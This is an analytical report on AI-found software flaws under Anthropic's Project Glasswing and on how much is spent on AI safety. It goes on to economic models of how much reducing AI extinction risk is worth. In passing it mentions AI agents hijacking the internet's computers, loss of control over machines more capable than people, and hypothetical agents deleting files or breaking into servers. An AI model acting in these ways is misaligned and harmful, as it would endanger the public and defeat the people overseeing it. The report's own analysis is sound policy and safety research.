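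By April 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations whose software much of the world depends on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that from August business customers could have the stronger Mythos 5 scan their code and see the results, without direct access to the model.

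Within weeks, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Companies like Mozilla can assign their own staff to fix flaws, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

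### Did patching keep up?

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals as of May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
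| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The share with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by 3 to 12 months, they would match its abilities between July 2026 and April 2027. November is nearly seven months after the launch, so these models may already be able to find the unpatched flaws.

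Not every item in the backlog is dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent. But a published patch protects only the people who install it.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting just 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to how fixes are defined. The lower figure, 217, is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, so outsiders can't judge the project as a whole.

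VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. The count is consistent with either explanation. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so both have an interest in how people interpret these numbers.

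In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected to being asked to trust Anthropic's claims without the details. Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws because they would help attackers. It partly addresses the objection by publishing a hash, a code computed from a finding's text, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash does not reveal the text, but it will not match if Anthropic later changes the text.

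Human work is the slowest step. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, about one in six. They confirmed 94% as real, but even a real flaw may not be worth a volunteer's time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity.

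More checking before bug reports are sent seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's much smaller service checks every finding and has reported 120 flaws, 80% of which maintainers have fixed. Paid staff also help. Companies used another of Anthropic's models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code.

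Patches can also help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. This leaves defenders less time to respond, so the customary 45 days for installing a patch may be too long.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed favouring defence across all technology in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called the approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It aims to keep technology moving quickly while putting extra effort into the kinds that make it easier to protect people than to harm them.

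Buterin's programme covers threats to physical safety, computers and public knowledge. It includes cleaner indoor air, early detection and better vaccines to defend against pandemics. Local power supplies and satellite internet would help communities through wars and disasters. Secure software and cryptography protect computers, and tools such as crowd-written notes on the social network X help people judge what they read.

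This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on who controls the defences. A supplier that screens DNA orders has to decide which customers look dangerous, whereas an air filter protects everyone in the room without such decisions and also works against ordinary flu. Buterin prefers defences like air filters where possible, because a powerful authority that protects people can also turn on them.

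Buterin does not assume that defences will be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, as a fallback limit if liability proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years.

### When attackers have the advantage

Some technologies may help attackers more than defenders, however much money goes to defence. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that harmful uses of AI are often easier to develop. An attacker can exploit one existing weakness with little planning, while defenders have to coordinate across many systems and keep adapting. The balance differs by field. A software patch can reach millions of machines in a day, while vaccinating a population takes much longer.

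Defence also has to work in every dangerous field, because attackers can choose where to strike. Suppose there are six such fields, and defences in each have an independent 90% chance of preventing catastrophe. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If a great success in software security raised that field's chance to 99%, the overall chance would rise only to 58%, leaving most of the danger in place.

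One reply is that people can shift the balance towards defence. The Singapore Consensus treats this as a research goal, and building AI systems that specialise in defence as one way to pursue it. Anthropic expects models like Mythos eventually to catch flaws before developers release their software, which would deprive attackers of many targets. The spread of open-weight models also helps defenders, who can run them on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks.

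Some measures also protect against many threats at once. Toner's examples include antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses, stocks of protective equipment, and plans for economic recovery after a major cyberattack. These are useful even if nobody predicts the exact attack. In the six-field example, a measure that raised every field from 90% to 95% would raise the total from 53% to 74%, far more than making one field nearly perfect would.

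These replies are strongest when threats arrive slowly enough for people to adapt. Toner is pessimistic about how the world would fare if several new kinds of attack came within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval. Toner also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against loss of control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Better software security would still make it harder for AI agents to hijack the internet's computers, as Amodei fears they might. But agents better than the defenders at finding flaws could exploit the ones the defenders missed.

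## How much is spent on AI safeguards?

Nobody tracks total spending on AI safety, so any estimate has to be pieced together from funders' announcements, government budgets and the little that AI companies publish. The total for 2026 is probably between $4 billion and $7 billion. Foundations and donors account for about $1.8 billion of that and governments for perhaps $150 million. The rest is spent on computing power inside AI companies, the part outsiders know least about.

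These sums cover research on safer models, testing, AI security and the training of new researchers. They leave out most of what the world spends on patching software and preparing for pandemics, although some of that spending also protects people from AI.

### Foundations and donors

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. It counts biosecurity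 separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026.

The other funders are much smaller, and their figures are rougher.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | Its half-year total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | Outside guess |
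| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | $100M | Plan stated in its job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M | $20M to $40M | Its own announcement |
| Schmidt Sciences | about $10M | about $20M | Outside guess |
| Smaller funds | about $20M | about $40M | Mostly outside guesses |
| Total | about $500M | about $1,800M | |

The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is especially uncertain. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026 and had announced about $130 million in grants by the summer. Its AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so a strict definition of safety research would exclude part of the money.

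The total is probably too high for three other reasons. First, funders give to each other's projects. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million to theirs would count the same money twice. Second, commitments take years to turn into spending. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Third, some of the money goes to capability restraint. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits on AI and off-switches as well as safety research.

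Much larger sums may come from people who got rich from AI. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) estimates that the company's seven co-founders hold about $99 billion of its stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Giving away 2% of the pledged amount each year would come to nearly $1.6 billion, almost as much as all the funders in the table combined. But the pledge is voluntary and revocable, the stock could fall, and nobody has said how much would go to safety. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety but also global health.

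Anthropic's charitable fund may add little to safety spending. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might, for example, help workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic keeps safety research inside the company because that research has commercial value as well as public benefit.

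### Governments

Britain is the biggest government funder whose budget is easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. It also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers and grew from £15 million in July 2025 to about £27 million by February 2026. Part of the £27 million came from OpenAI, Microsoft and other partners.

Other governments have published smaller amounts, though most of these figures are not recent. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI safety institute in 2024. The US National Science Foundation had a programme of about $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of it. The European Union offered a contract worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help with AI safety. Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, and Singapore put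 S$50 million into the research centre that later became its AI safety institute.

These budgets come to around $150 million a year when spread over the years they cover. That is surely an undercount, since several of the budgets are old and other countries' institutes are missing. Even if the true figure were three times as high, governments would be spending less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

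### Inside the companies

Anthropic has published a rare direct measurement, estimating that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The figure is self-reported and covers only one week. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures.

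The percentage can be turned into dollars, though only roughly. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The economist Li Gan looked at how much of such spending goes to research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's accounts, which put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. If that share applies to Anthropic, and all of it is research, then safety compute costs

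$40 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $1.75 billion a year.

A single company may spend about as much on safety compute as all the foundations have committed for the year. Some of the 73% could be internal use unrelated to research, which would lower the company's figure, while including salaries would raise it.

No similar figure is available for OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceX. If those four together spend between zero and twice as much as Anthropic on safety compute, the five companies spend about $2 billion to $5 billion a year on it. The overall total of $4 billion to $7 billion depends on that guess, and the upper end could easily be wrong by a few billion.

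The 6% also depends on what Anthropic calls safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. By that rule, Anthropic's share might be smaller. For instance, research that makes a model follow instructions better is good for safety but also makes the model easier to sell.

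### What the ratio depends on

People often compare safety spending with capability spending, and they get wildly different answers because they put different things on each side.

| Counted as safety | Counted as capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's 6% of Anthropic's research compute | The other 94% | 1 to 16 |
| Foundations and governments, $2 billion | Anthropic's other research compute, about $27 billion | 1 to 14 |
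| Foundations and governments, $2 billion | All AI-related investment, $1 trillion | 1 to 500 |
| The same plus Anthropic's safety compute, $3.7 billion | All AI-related investment, $1 trillion | 1 to 270 |

The $1 trillion is Goldman Sachs's estimate of worldwide AI investment in 2026, of which $581 billion is in the United States. It includes data centres, which are mostly used for things other than frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that the big frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and part of that serves customers. Counting only half of the trillion would change the ratio from 1:500 to 1:250.

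Counting safety staff at AI companies changes the last ratio in the table only modestly. If the large developers employed 300 safety researchers at $2 million each (both numbers are invented), the added $600 million would move the ratio from 1:270 to about 1:230.

Including content moderation in safety spending changes the ratio more. Meta said it spent about $5 billion on safety and security in 2023, mostly to keep harmful posts and accounts off its social networks. Adding a sum of that size brings the ratio to roughly 1 to 110. Including cybersecurity changes the ratio most. The research firm Gartner expected the world to spend about $240 billion on cybersecurity in 2026, which would bring the ratio to about 1 to 4. But companies would buy most of that protection even if frontier AI did not exist.

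It is less clear whether monitoring should be counted with safety research. OpenAI has said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Suppose a company with Anthropic's 6% added that much monitoring to all its research. For every 100 units of research compute, it would use 6 for safety research, 94 for other research, and another 20 for monitoring. Other research would then use less than 4 times as much compute as safety research and monitoring combined, compared with about 16 times as much as safety research alone. Monitoring is a safeguard, so leaving it out understates what companies do. However, a company can run a monitor without learning anything new about how to align its next model.

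The 1 to 16 ratio inside a company is probably the most useful of these for choosing between safeguards and restraint, because both sides use the same chips and a manager could move some from one to the other tomorrow. The 1 to 500 ratio better shows how small the independent part of the field is compared with the industry it is supposed to check.

### People and papers

Counting people avoids some of these problems, since it doesn't require deciding how much of a data centre counts as safety spending. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that there were about 400, with a range from 200 to 1,000. Both estimates focus on catastrophic risks and would miss many people who work on fairness, privacy or ordinary reliability.

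AI companies employ only a small share of these people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. That would still be some growth since 2023, when a set of guesses put the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at 25 to 95 people altogether.

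Headcount is also a less useful measure of safety research than it used to be, because AI agents now do part of the work. A safety team of 20 with a large compute budget may get more done than a team of 60 without one. Coefficient Giving has encouraged the organisations it funds to ask for more compute, though it still thinks there are too few people to work on all the promising projects.

Safety also makes up a small share of published AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that only about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, although the number of safety articles grew quickly over those years. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, up to 2025, based on their titles. The clearest result was that the safety share of Anthropic's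 publications fell steadily, to the point where someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI by their recent output might rank them equally.

That decline is weak evidence about effort, and it doesn't show that the budget was cut. A paper's title may not make its subject clear, and companies choose what to publish. Anthropic may do as much safety research as before while its product teams write more posts about coding tools.

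### From $9 million to $1.8 billion

Spending on AI safety used to be tiny. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the total at about $9 million for 2017. For 2019, 80,000 Hours counted about $40 million from funders connected with effective altruism. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Spending is now at least 35 times these figures, though people still quote them as if they were current.

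Open Philanthropy alone spent about $73 million in 2022. A rough model from 2023 estimated that the companies spent $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). It multiplied each safety team's estimated size by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. That method hardly works any more, because compute now costs far more than the people who use it.

Capability spending has grown faster still. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. Josh You estimates that spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI, which over two years is 16-fold and ninefold. Anthropic's annual compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to about $40 billion three years later.

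*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus for future shareholders, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is more than 400 times what the foundations expect to commit to AI safety in 2026, although Anthropic will spend the money over several years and use part of it for safety.

### Two targets that companies missed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to align superintelligence, and pledged to give it, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured to date. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Less than a year later both had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Citing about half a dozen people who knew of the team's work, Fortune then reported that it had never received anything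 close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a fixed share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company was growing very quickly. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year since, in line with its spending, it could have kept the pledge and still be devoting only about 0.7% of its compute (20% ÷ 27) to the problem in mid-2026.

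The 20% that OpenAI now reports for monitoring is used to watch existing systems. It is unrelated to the old pledge, which Sutskever and Leike wanted to use to find methods for systems that nobody had built.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, and many co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's promise, this was only a proposal, which nobody had to accept, but it is useful for comparison. Anthropic's 6% of research compute is less than a fifth of the proposed share. The comparison is loose, because the proposal applied to whole budgets and included ethical use, which covers a lot of work that Anthropic may not have counted. But Anthropic probably has the strongest reputation for safety of any frontier company, so its competitors are unlikely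 to be much closer to a third.

Whether a third would be too much or too little depends on how much risk the extra research would remove.

### Why companies spend too little

A company that makes its models safer pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. If it invents a better test for hidden goals and publishes it, competitors can use the test for free. If its safeguards prevent a pandemic, most of the people it saves are not its customers. Economists call such benefits external and expect profit-seeking companies to provide less of them than would be best for society, even if all their staff are well informed and mean well.

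The gap between what a company spends on AI safety and what would be best for the world can be large. Suppose one company's AI poses $100 billion of expected harm to the world, each $1 billion of safety research halves the remaining harm, and the company would bear a sixteenth of the harm through lawsuits and lost sales. If the company funds research until another dollar would save it less than a dollar, it will spend about $2.1 billion and leave $23 billion of expected harm. At that point, another dollar of research would still prevent about $16 of harm to the world. Continuing until another dollar prevents only one dollar of harm would bring total spending to about $6.1 billion and leave $1.4 billion of expected harm.

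These numbers are made up, but as long as each extra sum halves the remaining harm, a company that bears a sixteenth of that harm will stop spending four halvings too early. The problem is greater for the worst accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a $2 trillion disaster would already bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster costs $2 trillion or $10 trillion.

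Competition adds a second problem. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions and the first to finish wins. The danger grew with the number of teams and with how much they knew about each other's progress. Gan cites this model among several that explain why racing developers may neglect safety.

Anthropic tells investors something similar. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the company believes it will lose to its competitors unless it automates the work of improving AI, and it won't slow down alone. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Anthropic, at least, has the cash for safeguards. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But compute is scarce, and a company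 in a race wants it for capability research.

Companies still have good commercial reasons to pay for reliability, monitoring and security, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files and no company wants its model to break into somebody else's servers. They have much weaker commercial reasons to pay for research that helps everybody equally, or that matters only if a model far more capable than today's goes wrong. A figure like Anthropic's 6% combines all of this spending, and the share that goes to the research with the least commercial value could be much smaller.

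## How much would it be worth spending?

Companies have little reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people, so governments largely have to decide how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a method that US agencies already use for pollution limits and road safety. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much people alive today should pay to make it less likely to kill them. In an earlier paper, he asked instead when to stop development.

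### A life valued at $10 million

US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of dying, removing the risk saves one life on average, so it is worth $10 million in total, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years, at $5,000 a year. Jones rounds this to 5% of GDP.

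The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to eliminate the whole risk. If the money would remove only a tenth of the risk, they should pay at most $10,000.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculation. They think democratic governments should do the same, because counting the huge number of people who might one day live would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. By their method, AI alone accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of that.

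### Jones's model

To allow for how well the money works, Jones built a small model. People have an income *y* during a dangerous period. They spend *x* of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest, *c*. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), and if it doesn't, the danger is over for good. People choose the *x* that maximises

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

where *u* is the satisfaction they get from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

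*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

The left side is what people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what they gain when that dollar improves their chance of survival. Jones rearranges this to give the share of income, *s*, that they should spend:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk itself. *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If that life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, *v* is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess for η and 1% for δ, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

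Effectiveness and risk both change as people spend more, so the full model needs a curve. If people spend *z* years' worth of GDP in total, the curve is

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*z*]

The starting risk δ₀ is 1%. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, which Jones sets at half. One year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of that removable part, also set at half, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. These values for δ₀, φ and ξ are guesses, and Jones varies them.

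| Jones's assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, ten years to prepare | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

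Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a starting risk between 0 and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, still without counting future generations.

### Lower risks and weaker research

The runs that end at zero combine a low risk with money that does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate test for them. Spending nothing is best if

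ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

where *T* is the number of years to prepare and *W* is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Ten years from now, the rest of an average life will be worth about 120 years of consumption, so avoiding half of a 1% risk is worth 0.6. The baseline therefore gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

If the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%, the result is 0.3. If the risk stays at 1% but money is a fifth as effective, the result is 0.6. In both cases the best spending is zero, which the short calculation doesn't show. It still gives a ceiling of $10,000 per person for a 0.1% risk, or about 0.6% of GDP a year for two decades, but it can't be right to pay that for research that barely lowers the risk.

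### A mismatch of units

The baseline result conflicts with the short calculation it is supposed to refine. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending against ten years of income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the benefits look ten times too large relative to the costs. The mismatch is in both the March 2025 version of the paper and Jones's August slides. It also affects the simulations, so their percentages are too high.

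If the cost counts for all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the median answer to one version of the question in a large survey of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

Safety research can still be worth funding after this correction, because the result of zero depends on a very pessimistic curve. In the baseline, the first $100 billion lowers a 1% risk only to 0.9988%. To be worth it for the United States, that spending has to save 10,000 lives on average, which means lowering the risk to about 0.997%. A few good discoveries might lower it far more, since the first billions spent on a young field could easily achieve more per dollar than the last trillion. Jones's curve hardly allows for this, because removing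 half of the removable risk takes a whole year's GDP.

### Why *The Economics of p(doom)* gets larger numbers

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) concludes that society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid human extinction from AI, even if the risk is very low. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who chooses on behalf of humanity at the moment when AI takes over the world's important decisions. In the good outcome, the economy then grows by 5% to 40% a year forever. In the bad outcomes, everyone dies, either at once because the AI has the wrong goals, or after 50 years because its goals turn out to be wrong later. They calculate how much consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of the good outcome.

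With a 10% chance of immediate extinction, 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of delayed extinction, the planner would give up 25%. That share ranges from 12% to 98% across the growth and discount rates tested, which is where the figure of "at least 10%" comes from.

Growiec and Prettner link this last case to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of doom below 0.01%. But they reach 0.01% by also assuming a 50% chance that such powerful AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. Their planner pays after both have happened, when the remaining risk is about 2%. On those assumptions, the chance today that both will happen is one in 200. Dividing the benefit by 200 cuts the payment from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%, or roughly $27 billion a year for the United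 States. That is still several times the $4 billion to $7 billion the whole world probably spends on AI safety, but far below 10%.

Two assumptions explain most of the remaining difference from Jones. Growiec and Prettner's planner pays to eliminate the risk with certainty, so the amount doesn't depend on how effective research is. The planner also counts the loss of an endless future of very fast growth, while Jones counts only the remaining lives of people alive now, valued at today's incomes.

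The amount worth spending also depends on attitudes to risk. The 10% figure assumes that doubling a person's consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich they already are. Growiec and Prettner think it more realistic that each doubling adds less than the last, in which case the planner would pay almost everything to avoid extinction. This change also lowers the highest immediate extinction risk that the planner would accept to build the AI, from 45% to 0.28% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

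### From a justified total to a funding gap

The difference between optimal spending in these models and what the world spends now is an apparent funding gap. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which is about 45 to 80 times current world spending. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims a larger shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or more than a thousandfold.

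One commenter on the post asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The commenter doubted that money could easily reduce AI risk, because many people who work on that risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

Even if $310 billion a year were the right amount eventually, the field could not use it now. That would be about $280 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Most of it would have to go to computing power, or to recruiting people who would need years to learn the work.

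Whether the next $1 billion is worth spending doesn't depend on the right total. At $10 million a life, it is worth spending if it saves 100 American lives on average, which requires lowering the risk of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. That seems a small reduction to expect from a good research programme, though nobody can measure whether a particular programme achieves it.

Researchers also dispute the size of the risk. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from under 0.01% to over 95%, including 0.38% from a group of skilled forecasters. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a conference response to Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, who complained that many questions in the survey of AI researchers take a "doomer" perspective. Shulman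 and Thornley, who take the danger seriously, call the AI figures the most speculative of those they use.

A low estimate of the risk reduces how much is worth spending, but it may still justify an increase. At a risk of 0.01%, the short calculation gives a ceiling of $1,000 per American, or about $17 billion a year over two decades. Whether a government should spend close to that depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

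### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones argues that such sums are neither absurd nor politically impossible, citing as evidence a comparable sacrifice the United States has already made against a small risk of death. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP while trying to avoid it. Jones doesn't say that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28% of a year's GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

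Covid-19 differs from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. Lashkari points out that the deaths were visible and the costs were well defined. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

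Chevalier therefore looks at asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on a programme that lowered Americans' risk of dying in an asteroid strike by 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 lives saved, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's method would have justified spending ten times as much. Countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing, presumably because they can rely on the Americans.

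This is evidence of what governments will pay, and they may well be paying too little. Even at $750,000 a life, a 1% risk would justify spending up to $7,500 per person, or nearly $130 billion a year for the United States over two decades. Chevalier calls it incontrovertible that society should invest significantly more against AI risk, but she expects free-riding to be worse than with asteroids, because countries can also profit from developing AI while others pay for safety.

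### Research or restraint?

In Jones's model, *x* is money spent on lowering the risk, but the model doesn't specify which methods work. In his August slides, he says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, then asks which strategies are effective. He mentions two possibilities, slowing down while investing in safety research and concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medicine.

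Lashkari doubts that one can separate investment in safety from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. He does not expect that to happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right about the method, Jones's calculations support giving up some of AI's economic benefits, and more research grants would be a poor substitute. The Covid-19 comparison also fits that reading better, because most of the 4% of GDP was output people gave up by cutting back on normal activity, and paying scientists was only a small part of the fight against the virus.

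## What should new money for safeguards pay for first?

Jones does not settle which safeguards are worth funding, and donors now have to decide because the money is growing faster than the field that spends it. More money would still help many projects, but several basic safeguards are held back more by outside researchers' lack of access to the models they want to test, or by developers not using methods that already work.

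### Money, people, chips and access

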